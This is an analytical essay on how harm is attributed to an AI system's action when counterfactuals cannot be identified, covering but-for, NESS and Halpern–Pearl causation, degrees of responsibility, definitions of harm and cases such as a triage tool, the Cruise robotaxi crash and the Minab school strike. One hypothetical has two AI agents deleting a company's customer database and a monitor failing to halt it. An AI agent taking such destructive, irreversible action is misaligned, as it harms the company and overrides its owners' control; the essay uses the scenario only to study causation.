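# Attributing Harm to an AI System's Action When the Counterfactual Cannot Be Identified

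## What it means to attribute a harm to an AI action

To attribute a harm to an AI system's action is to judge that something the system did on a particular occasion caused the harm. People make such judgements after accidents, in lawsuits and in reports to regulators, often without knowing what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Suppose a hospital uses software to sort arriving patients by urgency, and it wrongly labels a patient low risk. The doctor sends her home, and she dies.

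We can't say that the label caused her death, because we don't know whether the doctor followed it or would have discharged her anyway. We also don't know whether her disease was treatable, so we can't tell whether she would have survived if the doctor had kept her in the hospital.

Hospitals already use AI to help triage patients. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool used in three American emergency departments. The tool uses a patient's age, vital signs, main complaint and similar data to estimate the risk of outcomes such as intensive care or death. It then recommends an urgency level from 1 to 5, which the nurse may accept or override. After the departments adopted the tool, the share of visits at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. If such a system errs and a patient dies, existing law may be inadequate for the case.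 The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI, because harms "can be difficult to trace to specific design choices" and because developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility. AI agents that work with little human oversight add to the uncertainty.

### The example as a causal model

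The action in the example is the low-risk label that this patient received, not the triage system as a whole or the hospital's decision to buy it. The context is the set of background facts, known or unknown, that together with the action determine the outcome. In the example, these facts are what kind of doctor saw her and whether the disease was treatable.

A causal model is a set of equations that work out each event from the things it depends on, with the context as their input. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, builds one for a forest fire. He writes 1 for a thing that happens and 0 for a thing that does not. If lightning and a dropped match are each enough to start the fire, then the value for "fire" is the larger of the values for "lightning" and "match". The triage case needs two equations:

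- Sent home = 1 if the doctor would discharge her whatever the label. If the doctor follows the label, sent home = 1 for a low-risk label and 0 for a high-risk one.
- Death = the larger of "sent home" and "untreatable".

The second equation has the same shape as Halpern's fire. Going home is enough for death, and so is an untreatable disease.

Nobody has to be able to write out every equation. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) model the crash of a simulated self-driving car with one yes-or-no input for each obstacle on the track and one output, whether the car crashes in the same way. They treat the neural network that steers the car as a black box, so they remove an obstacle and run the simulator again to see the result. A hospital cannot rerun what happened to a patient, so whoever judges the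 triage case has to reason through the equations instead.

That reasoning yields a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had the action been different while everything it does not affect stayed the same. To work one out, we change the label, keep the context and solve the equations again. The label normally depends on the patient's vital signs, but here we overwrite it and leave her vital signs unchanged, so that we compare outcomes for the same woman with the same disease. Comparing patients who received high-risk labels with patients who received low-risk ones would not do this, because the first group may well die more often due to being sicker.

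It also needs a baseline, the alternative that replaces the actual label. With a correct, high-risk label as the baseline, the results in the four possible contexts are as follows.

| Doctor | Disease | With the low-risk label (actual) | With a high-risk label (counterfactual) | Was the label a but-for cause of death? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the label | Treatable | Sent home, dies | Admitted, survives | Yes |
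| Followed the label | Untreatable | Sent home, dies | Admitted, dies | No |
| Would have discharged her anyway | Treatable | Sent home, dies | Sent home, dies | No |
| Would have discharged her anyway | Untreatable | Sent home, dies | Sent home, dies | No |

A but-for cause is an action without which the harm would not have occurred. The label was a but-for cause of the death only in the first row, while the doctor's decision to send her home was one in both rows with a treatable disease. In the second row, the label caused the discharge but not the death. She died at home instead of on a ward, which her family may count as a separate harm. An attribution therefore has to specify both the action and the harm.

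The table lists possibilities without weighting them, so one row in four does not mean a probability of one quarter. In a hospital where nearly every doctor follows the label and most patients with this disease recover under treatment, the first row would be by far the most likely. New evidence can also rule out rows. An investigator might learn from an autopsy that the disease was treatable, or from a log that the doctor signed the discharge before the label appeared on the screen. Often, though, the available evidence cannot distinguish between the remaining rows. The investigator then needs a policy of either blaming the label only if it is a cause in every remaining row (skeptical attribution) or blaming it if it is a cause in at least one (credulous attribution).

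A third kind of doctor would have admitted the patient whatever the label. The patient was discharged, so no such doctor handled this case, which is why the table has four rows instead of six. A low-risk label is sufficient for death if it would cause death across a range of contexts. Such doctors still affect whether the label is sufficient, because it would not cause death where they are on duty.

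Clinicians do seem to differ in whether they follow a wrong AI suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Many readers evidently followed the wrong suggestions, but a good number, mostly the experienced ones, did not. Because the researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, the percentages do not carry over to a working hospital.

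### How the baseline changes the answer

If the baseline is a correct label, the question is whether the error killed the patient. Someone else may ask whether she would have lived if the hospital had used no triage software, or if it had kept the older scoring rule that the software replaced, perhaps a points table for pulse, breathing and blood pressure.

Suppose, as in the first row of the table, that the doctor follows labels and the disease was treatable. Compared with a correct label, the low-risk label caused the death. With no label, the doctor would have relied on his own examination. If he would have missed the disease too, he would have sent her home and she would have died, so the label was not a but-for cause compared with no label. Compared with the older rule, whether the label caused the death depends on whether the rule would have given her a high score, which would have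 got her admitted, or a low one, which would have sent her home.

These verdicts do not contradict each other, because each is based on comparing the label with a different baseline. But each baseline involves a different unknown. The doctor's unaided opinion probably cannot be recovered. The old rule's score is easier to recover, because the hospital can still apply the rule to the patient's recorded data.

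Writers on harm have not settled on one baseline. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) measure harm against a default action that depends on the setting, such as a placebo when the question is about a medicine or standard clinical practice when it is about a negligent decision. A later paper, *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), uses the existing standard of care wherever there is more than one treatment. For the triage system, that would mean the older rule or doctors working alone. But a hospital can then escape attribution because its earlier practice was bad. If the old rule also missed patients like this one, the new system's miss made no difference under this baseline. A correct-label baseline prevents this, but it also counts errors as causes when nobody yet knew how to avoid them.

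Data cannot settle which counterfactual to use. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2016) discusses lawsuits in which public authorities sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers. The companies could argue that smoking reduces the total burden on health services because smokers die younger, but courts have usually refused to admit this defence. As a matter of policy, they compare the actual world with one in which everybody lives exactly as long as they in fact did, but in better health because they smoked less. Under this comparison, the companies cannot count savings from early deaths in their favour.

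### Average effect, single cause and responsibility

People often confuse three questions about a case like this: whether the system raises the risk of death on average, whether this label caused this death, and who should be held responsible for the death.

The average effect is a comparison between groups. Dawid and colleagues call this the study of the effects of causes, as opposed to the causes of effects, and illustrate the difference with aspirin. In their example, headaches disappear within half an hour in 30% of the people who take aspirin and in 12% of those who do not. Those rates are enough for Ann, who has a headache, to decide whether to take aspirin. Now suppose she took it and her headache went away. Whether the aspirin cured her depends on whether this headache would have gone away anyway, which she can no longer observe. The two rates are relevant to that question but do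 not generally determine the answer.

Some hospital AI tools seem to help on average. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) found that nurses were more accurate at identifying patients who needed critical care when they used an AI triage tool. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) describes a tool that alerts rapid response teams when a patient is at risk of getting worse. In a study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, mortality dropped from 23.1% to 18.6%. In Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients at Risk Earlier*, the researchers attributed the benefit to a likely combination of staff education, greater clinical awareness, alerts in the health record and automatic calls to the response teams, so even this average benefit can't be credited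 to the software alone.

A fall in mortality is also a net figure, equal to the deaths that a change averts minus any that it causes. Richens and colleagues show that two treatments can have the same net figure even though only one of them kills patients. In their example, a disease kills half of the people who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Out of a hundred patients, 20 die with either treatment, compared with 50 without treatment. All 20 who die with the first treatment would have died anyway, but ten of the 20 who die with the second would have lived without treatment. So a treatment that cuts deaths by more than half can still be the but-for cause of half of the deaths that remain.

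A triage system that is safer than doctors alone can still cause a particular death. Suppose doctors working alone would send home 20 treatable patients in every 10,000, all of whom would die, and the system reduces that number to 12. Unless all 12 are among the original 20, the system has sent home someone the doctors would have kept. Compared with doctors alone, it caused that person's death, even though it prevented more deaths than it caused. Conversely, a system that makes care worse on average may have had nothing to do with the death of a patient whose disease was untreatable.

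Error rates are even less useful for deciding whether a tool's action caused harm in a single case. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found four real-world studies, all of simpler rule-based tools. The tools rated between 2% and 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were, though the studies defined this error differently, and none assessed adverse events. These percentages count wrong labels, and as the table shows, a wrong label may not have caused a death that followed it.

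Responsibility depends on what people knew or should have known, as well as on causation. Halpern describes a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of whom knows which. That marksman alone causes the prisoner's death, but Halpern's measure of blame assigns one tenth to each of the ten. He also describes a doctor whose drug kills a patient because of a side effect in people with high blood pressure. The treatment was a cause of the death, but the doctor is perhaps not to blame if he had no idea of the side effect, though a court may care more about what he should have known. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) likewise includes both the causal facts and the agent's beliefs about what could happen in its formal definition.

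An AI system can be held responsible for a harm even when its action made no difference to the outcome. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) considers an AI that decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. The paper calls a bad outcome avoidable if a person deciding alone would have prevented it, and inevitable otherwise. It holds the AI and the designers of the flagging mechanism responsible for avoidable outcomes. For inevitable outcomes, it holds the human decision-maker responsible if the AI flagged the case, and the AI and the designers responsible if the AI did not. They are responsible even though a flag would have changed nothing, because the paper's standard for a responsible system is that it always considers asking for help.

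Someone who doubts that software can answer for anything can still accept the point about its designers. The developer of the triage system may owe the hospital an explanation for the wrong label even if the patient could not have been saved, and the hospital can start repairs without knowing which row of the table is true. But before it tells the patient's family that the label caused her death, the hospital needs to know which row is true or have a defensible rule for deciding without knowing.

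## Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes of a single event

Even if the hospital learned everything it wanted to know about how the doctor reached his decision and whether the disease was treatable, the patient's family and the software's developer could still disagree about whether the label caused her death. "Cause" has several definitions, and they give different answers when more than one thing would have been enough to produce the harm.

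### But-for and sufficient causes

The but-for test is the standard test of causation in law. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives it two conditions: the action and the harm both occurred, and some alternative to the action would have prevented the harm in the same context. The low-risk label passes this test only if the doctor followed it and the disease was treatable.

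A sufficient cause is an action that would bring about the harm across a stated range of contexts, so whether an action qualifies depends heavily on the range. If we include doctors who would admit the patient whatever the label, there are six possible contexts. The patient dies in five of them with a low-risk label and in four with a high-risk label, so the label changes the outcome in only one. She dies under either label if her disease is untreatable or if her doctor would send her home regardless.

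If we narrow the range to treatable patients whose doctors follow the labels, every patient labelled low-risk dies and every patient labelled high-risk survives. A hospital deciding what to repair may care more about how many of its patients fall within that range than about the one death, because the same error would kill any of them. But we can't identify the cause of the one death from sufficiency alone, because anything is "sufficient" for a death that was going to happen anyway.

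### Wright's NESS test

The but-for test fails when lightning and a dropped match both start a forest fire and either would have burned the forest without the other. Neither is a but-for cause, so under this test the fire seems to have had no cause.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test to deal with such cases. The letters stand for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, puts the test into the language of causal models. An action is a direct NESS cause of an event if we can find a set of other facts, possibly empty, such that:

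- the action and the other facts all actually occurred;
- together they guarantee the event, whatever values the model's other variables take;
- the other facts without the action do not guarantee it.

The lightning and the match each pass the NESS test, because each guarantees the fire by itself and an empty set of facts does not. An action is a NESS cause of a later harm if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from one to the other.

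In the triage case, the test separates doctors whom the but-for test treats alike. A doctor who would have discharged the patient anyway might be any of these three:

- He signed the discharge before the label appeared.
- He read the label and also examined her, and took each as reason enough to send her home.
- He relied on the label alone. If it had been high-risk, he would have examined her, missed the disease and overruled the label.

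The but-for test excludes the label as a cause in all three cases. The NESS test excludes it only for the doctor who signed early, because the label played no part in his decision. The doctor with two reasons sends the patient home if the label is low-risk or the examination finds nothing, so the label alone guarantees the discharge. The discharge then guarantees her death, since her disease was treatable and she went without treatment. The same reasoning applies to the doctor who never examined her. Wright would call the label weakly necessary, because one sufficient set needed it even though another set would have produced the same result.

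A critic can reasonably ask what "sufficient" means. In Halpern's example, Pamela drinks tea that Claire has poisoned, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking together look sufficient for death, and the drinking alone does not, so the test appears to count the poisoning as a cause of a death by shooting. Wright answers that the poison kills only if Pamela is still alive when it takes effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition doesn't make the set any more sufficient, because Pamela dies whether or not it holds. He also asks where the list of conditions should stop, and whether it must include that Pamela was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote.

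Beckers answers by letting the equations define sufficiency, so that a condition counts if the model contains it. This makes the test precise, but a crude model can still give a bad answer. Suppose the model contains the variables "sent home" and "untreatable", and the patient with the untreatable disease dies if either is true. Then "sent home" guarantees death by itself, and the label becomes a NESS cause of her death even though no treatment could have saved her. We can correct this by adding the event "dies for lack of a treatment that would have worked", which requires both a discharge and a treatable disease. Death now occurs if that event occurs or the disease is untreatable. Because her disease was untreatable, the event did not occur, and the label is no longer a cause.

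### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl took another route. They kept the counterfactual comparison but allowed the investigator to hold some facts fixed while making it. Under the version that Halpern published in 2015, an action X = x is a cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The action and the harm both occurred.
2. There is a set W of other facts such that, if we hold everything in W at its actual value and change X to some other value x′, the harm does not occur.
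3. No smaller part of the action meets the first two conditions.

The last condition stops "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" from counting as the cause of a fire. The set W may be empty, which reduces the definition to the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause under this definition.

The doctor who relied on the label alone did not examine the patient. If we hold that fixed and change the label to high-risk, he has no reason to send her home. She is admitted and survives, so the label was a cause of her death. This scenario is strange, because a high-risk label would have led him to examine her, but it isolates how the death actually happened.

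When the doctor has two reasons, changing the label alone would not save the patient, whatever we hold fixed, because the doctor's examination also found nothing, and that is enough for a discharge. To save the patient, we have to change both the label and the examination result. Under the definition, the pair is therefore a cause, and each member is "part of a cause".

| How the doctor came to send her home | Disease | But-for cause? | NESS cause? | Modified Halpern–Pearl cause? |
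|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the label | Treatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relied on the label, but would have overruled a high-risk one | Treatable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Had two reasons, the label and his own examination | Treatable | No | Yes | Part of a cause |
| Signed the discharge before the label appeared | Treatable | No | No | No |
| Followed the label | Untreatable | No | No | No |

The last row uses the more detailed model of an untreatable disease.

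Halpern limits W to actual values because the 2001 and 2005 versions of the definition let investigators assume facts that were false, which led them to identify odd causes. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires his own. A loads the gun, B does not fire, and C shoots the prisoner. The 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause of the death because it would have mattered if B had fired and C had not. The 2005 version corrected this, but if a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody had poisoned, it still counts that as a cause of the drinker's survival. Under the 2015 version, neither loading the gun nor adding the antidote is a cause by itself.

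Halpern concedes that he can show a definition of causation is useful but knows of no convincing way to show that it is the right one. The rival definitions agree in many cases. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a NESS-style test matches the Halpern–Pearl definition of the time. These conditions hold in every example that Halpern and Pearl had considered. Beckers objects that this test is not really Wright's, because it sometimes fails to count a but-for cause as a cause.

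### Overdetermination, preemption and omission

If two AI agents that manage a company's customer database both send a command to delete it at the same instant, and either command would have been enough, the loss is overdetermined. Neither command is a but-for cause of the loss, but both are NESS causes, and under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition each is part of a cause.

If the database instead required commands from both agents before deleting anything, each command would be a but-for cause, and so a cause on all three definitions. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition, each command is a cause in both set-ups. Only the 2015 version distinguishes the two set-ups, which Halpern regards as an advantage.

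However, whether a command is "part of a cause" depends on how much detail the model contains. Halpern shows this with the forest fire, and his reasoning also applies to the two agents. If we add events that record whether the first agent deleted the database alone, the second did, or both did, we can hold fixed that neither agent deleted it alone. Removing either command then leaves the database intact in the model, so each command becomes a full cause. If we add only the event "the second agent deleted it alone", the first agent's command becomes the sole cause and the second agent's command is not part of any cause.

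Halpern defends this result by saying that the variables express what we care about. But in a dispute between the two agents' vendors, each would care about something different and build its model accordingly. More broadly, he answers that people should argue about which model best represents the events, as lawyers already do informally. I think this answer is right but limited, and it means nobody should accept a verdict without seeing the list of variables.

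Now suppose that the first agent's command arrives a second earlier and deletes the database, leaving nothing for the second agent's command to delete. Philosophers call this preemption. The first command is still not a but-for cause, because the second would have done the same damage. But if we hold fixed the fact that the second command deleted nothing, the database would have survived without the first command, so the first command was a cause. The same reasoning does not make the second command a cause, because the first command destroys the data whatever the second agent does. The NESS test gives the same results. These results depend on a model that distinguishes sending a command from deleting data with it. Without that distinction, the case looks like overdetermination, and the agent whose command had no effect shares the blame.

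The NESS test has trouble with a variant in which the first agent stays silent and the second deletes the database. The silence left the data there for the second agent to delete, so it belongs to a chain of direct NESS causes ending in the loss, even though the data would also have been lost if the first agent had sent its command. Beckers calls the equivalent result in a case of two rock-throwers unacceptable, and adds a requirement that some alternative to the action would not have led to the same harm along the same chain of events or part of it. The silence fails this requirement because a command from the first agent would have destroyed the data along part of the same chain. When the first agent does send its command, the command meets the requirement because silence would have led to the loss only through an extra step, the second agent's deletion.

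The same definitions apply to omissions. Suppose a monitoring program could have halted the deletion but did not. In the causal model, "halt sent" has the value 0, and we ask what would have happened if the value had been 1. If a halt would have saved the database, the failure to send one is a but-for cause. If the system requires halts from two monitors and both fail to send one, neither omission is a but-for cause, because a single halt would not have saved the database. Each is still a NESS cause and part of a Halpern–Pearl cause.

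There are too many omissions to count them all as causes. Every program and employee with the power to halt the deletion also failed to do so. Halpern raises the same problem by asking whether, when a patient's doctor fails to treat him, the 99 other doctors who did not treat him are also causes. Part of the answer is to state which variables are in the model. Another part comes from work by Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, who rank possible situations by how normal they are and ignore those less normal than what actually happened. A monitor exists to send halts, so a situation in which it sends one is normal, and its failure to send one can be a cause. Nobody expects a payroll program that happens to have administrator rights to guard the database, so its failure to halt the deletion does not count as a cause.

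### Degree of responsibility

These definitions treat an outcome's only cause and one of a thousand contributing causes in much the same way. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* proposes a degree of responsibility to distinguish them. For an action that is a cause, the degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts we would have to change to make the outcome depend on that action. An action that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

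In their example, if a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other supporters must switch sides before any one supporter's vote is decisive, so each supporter scores 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so each scores 1.

The triage label could come from a similar vote. Suppose five models each rate the patient and the majority decides:

| Vote for the low-risk label | Other votes that must change (k) | Score of each model that voted low-risk |
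|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4–1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5–0 | 2 | 1/3 |

A model that voted high-risk scores 0. The two agents that simultaneously deleted the database score 1/2 each, because either agent's command would have determined whether the database was deleted only if the other agent had not issued its own.

A court could not use these scores directly to divide compensation, because they need not add up to 1. They total 3 for the three models in the majority of a 3–2 vote and 5/3 for the five models in a unanimous vote. The scores also rest on the older kind of Halpern–Pearl definition, which lets us consider votes other than those actually cast.

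Halpern himself calls the measure naive. In one example, one voter controls eight votes and another three, and both support the winner. If the first voter must cast all eight together, he scores 1 and the second scores 0. If he may split them, the second voter's score rises to 1/2, and it would stay there even if she had one vote and he had a thousand. Halpern considers giving variables different weights, or making responsibility fall faster, as 1/2 to the power k. He also cites some experimental evidence that people assign responsibility roughly as the original formula does, though later work suggests that they consider the number of different ways an action could become decisive as well as the fewest changes needed.

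The score assumes we know the context. When we do not, Chockler and Halpern average the score over the possible contexts and call the result the degree of blame.

### The San Francisco robotaxi crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car, which belonged to General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise, also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it before its final stop. She survived. This account of the collisions comes from an investigation for Cruise and General Motors by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

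The engineering consultancy Exponent, which examined why the car kept moving, found that it failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her and incorrectly determined its own position, Carrier Management (2024) reported. Because of these errors, the car continued instead of making an emergency stop. Cruise said the car had classified the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one and had therefore pulled forward.

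Whether the robotaxi caused her injuries depends on which injuries are in question. It did not contribute to those from the Nissan's impact, which happened before it touched her. The Nissan driver was also a but-for cause of the injuries from the robotaxi's first impact, because he threw her into its lane. Cruise says that its car "unavoidably struck her". If that is correct, no other way of driving at that moment would have prevented the impact, so the car's driving was not a but-for cause of those injuries when compared with that of a careful driver in the same position.

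By contrast, if the baseline is an emergency stop, the decision to pull forward was a but-for cause of the dragging and of any injuries it added. So was the Nissan's impact, because without it the woman would not have been under the car. Both causes were needed, as when a forest is so wet that it takes both lightning and a match to start a fire.

The sources differ on how much injury the dragging added. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said that the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) states that the dragging caused serious injuries. The department's wording is safer without medical evidence that separates the injuries caused by the dragging from the others.

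How an investigator records the harm can also decide the verdict. Suppose the investigator records only whether she was seriously injured, and the first two impacts had already seriously injured her. An emergency stop would not have changed that entry, so the dragging would not be a but-for cause of it, however much it hurt her. To avoid this result, an investigator has to record the injuries added by the dragging separately.

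Cruise's managers made a related mistake. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, their focus on correcting media reports that the robotaxi had caused the accident led them to tell officials about the Nissan and leave out the dragging. The Nissan did cause the initial collision, but that did not make it irrelevant that the robotaxi then dragged the woman.

The same reasoning applies to the three errors Exponent identified in the car's software. Each was a but-for cause of the dragging only if correcting it alone would have triggered an emergency stop. If each error alone was enough to keep the car moving, the dragging was overdetermined, and correcting only one would not have prevented it.

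In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo robotaxi in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). He died. Investigators can't divide a death into earlier and added injuries. They would have to ask whether he would have survived the first impact, and whether anything the Waymo did, rather than its mere presence, made a difference.

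### Causing an outcome and harming someone

An action can cause an outcome that a person would have preferred to avoid, yet not harm that person. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. His decision is a but-for cause of Robin's having no clubs, but he has only failed to benefit Robin. An action can also harm people who would have fared just as badly without it. In another of the paper's examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp and kills everyone in it, when rebels were about to destroy the camp anyway. Most people would say that the drone harmed the refugees.

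Definitions of harm therefore need something more than a definition of cause. *Counterfactual Harm*, by Richens, Beard and Thompson, adds a default action. The paper assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person affected. When the context is known, the harm is

max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility).

When the context is unknown, the paper averages this quantity over what might have happened under the default. Suppose survival has utility 1, death has utility 0, and the default is a correct label. Then the triage label did harm of 1 to the treatable patient whose doctor followed it, and no harm to the untreatable one.

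The paper has no general rule for choosing the default, so the person asking about harm has to supply it. If a passing stranger does not treat a sick person, the natural default is no treatment, so the stranger did no harm. But a doctor who withholds a treatment that guidelines require may have done a great deal of harm, because the natural default is then the treatment.

Cases of preemption also require a choice about which effects of an action to count. If Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have done so, a comparison with what would have happened without Alice's theft shows no harm, because Bob loses his clubs either way. Richens and colleagues therefore allow a "path-specific" calculation, which leaves out the effect of Alice's theft on Eve. Alice's theft then counts as harmful, because the calculation holds fixed the fact that Eve did not rob Bob.

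Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. They say that an action harms someone if:

- the actual outcome is worse for that person than the default utility; and
- the action, compared with some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one, on the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

The investigator considers every alternative action in the model, without picking one as the default. The default utility is the utility that the affected person could reasonably expect, and it varies with the setting. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

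The paper applies this to a case much like the triage one. A hospital uses software that detects brain tumours more accurately than people do, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family points out that a human would probably have found it. The hospital replies that using the software is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default. Their definition makes the disagreement explicit but does not determine who is right.

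The two accounts disagree about the doctor who relied on the label but would have overruled a high-risk one. Suppose the default outcome is survival or, in the account that uses default actions, the default action is a correct label. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, there is harm because the label caused the death. Under the other account, a plain calculation gives no harm because the patient would have gone home anyway. It gives harm only if the investigator chooses the path-specific version and holds fixed that the doctor did not examine her.

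Beckers and colleagues also distinguish harm from strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not have turned out even worse. In their example, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in eight seconds, but its driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him slightly. Holding fixed that he did not hit the stationary car, steering into the fence caused his injury, so it harmed him. It did not strictly harm him if the only alternative was to do nothing, because he would then have had a much worse crash. Bob claims that he could have avoided both the stationary car and the fence if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes an alert as an option, the car strictly harmed him. The manufacturer and Bob disagree about which actions belong in the model.

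The main objection to measuring harm against a default action is that the default action itself can never count as harmful. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a medicine and sets off a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, and the guidelines recommend the medicine, the doctor took the default action and the calculated harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, and that choosing an action as the default does not imply that it is harmless. To find out what the medicine did, one should compare it with no treatment, which gives a harm above zero. The reply works, but it makes harm, like causation, relative to a baseline.

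Richens and colleagues argue, against Beckers and colleagues, that causing a bad outcome is not enough for harm. In their example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch the river. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. No decision by the officer could have saved him. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire and imagine a rescue attempt, neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier lives. The officer's decision therefore counts as a cause of the death, and as a harm. Restricting the claim to strict harm does not help, because the soldier would have been no worse off if the officer had attempted a rescue.

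Halpern's work on normality suggests a reply. The imagined rescue succeeds only if the first sharpshooter holds his fire in the very situation where he always shoots. That is less normal than what happened, so a normality ranking could exclude it, and the officer would then not count as a cause. But the same ranking might also stop the agent that deleted the database first from counting as a cause. To count that agent as a cause, we had to imagine the second agent's command reaching an intact database and deleting nothing, which is just as abnormal. Chockler and Halpern notice the problem in the case of two children throwing rocks at a bottle, where we have to imagine that the second child's accurate throw somehow misses. They can avoid it by imagining that the second child never threw, but the 2015 definition does not allow this, because the second child did throw.

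## Why data often cannot settle what would have happened

All of these definitions require a context. After a real death, an investigator has records of what happened and perhaps statistics on similar patients, and must infer from them what would have happened with a different label. This inference often fails because several answers fit the evidence equally well.

When data cannot settle what would have happened, the missing property is called identification. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, call a quantity identifiable if any two causal models that satisfy the assumptions and imply the same data also imply the same value for that quantity. The quantity that matters most here is the probability of necessity (PN), the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the action, given that both occurred. For the triage system, PN is the probability that a patient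 who received a low-risk label and died would have lived with a high-risk label.

Suppose an autopsy shows that the patient's disease was treatable, and we assume that her doctor would have followed either label. Then only one context remains, and the probability of necessity (PN) is 1. If we drop the assumption about the doctor, he might have discharged her anyway, and PN could be anything from 0 to 1. Data on more patients would not narrow that range. Going from 50 patients to 5,000 improves an imprecise estimate, but it can't help us choose between two models that fit the data equally well at any sample size.

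Four obstacles can leave a counterfactual open, and releasing more information does not remove all of them.

| Obstacle | In the triage case | Could disclosure remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or withheld facts | The hospital has not released the log of when the doctor signed the discharge | Yes, if the record exists |
| Nobody can observe the same case both with and without the action | The patient received only one label | No, though assumptions can sometimes fill the gap |
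| Randomness in the system or in people's responses | The doctor follows some labels and ignores others for no apparent reason | Only if the randomness has a source that someone recorded |
| Unspecified baseline | Nobody has said whether to compare the label with a correct one or with none | No, because someone has to choose |

### Missing facts and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of dead at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media gave a total of 182, according to Egypt Independent. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and recommends targets. The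 New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but does not create targets directly.

Press accounts of what went wrong rely mostly on unnamed officials. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources took part in an unreleased Pentagon review. American databases had listed the compound as a military site for years, although walls had apparently separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven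 to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

Other accounts hold people more responsible. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. Three sources later told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

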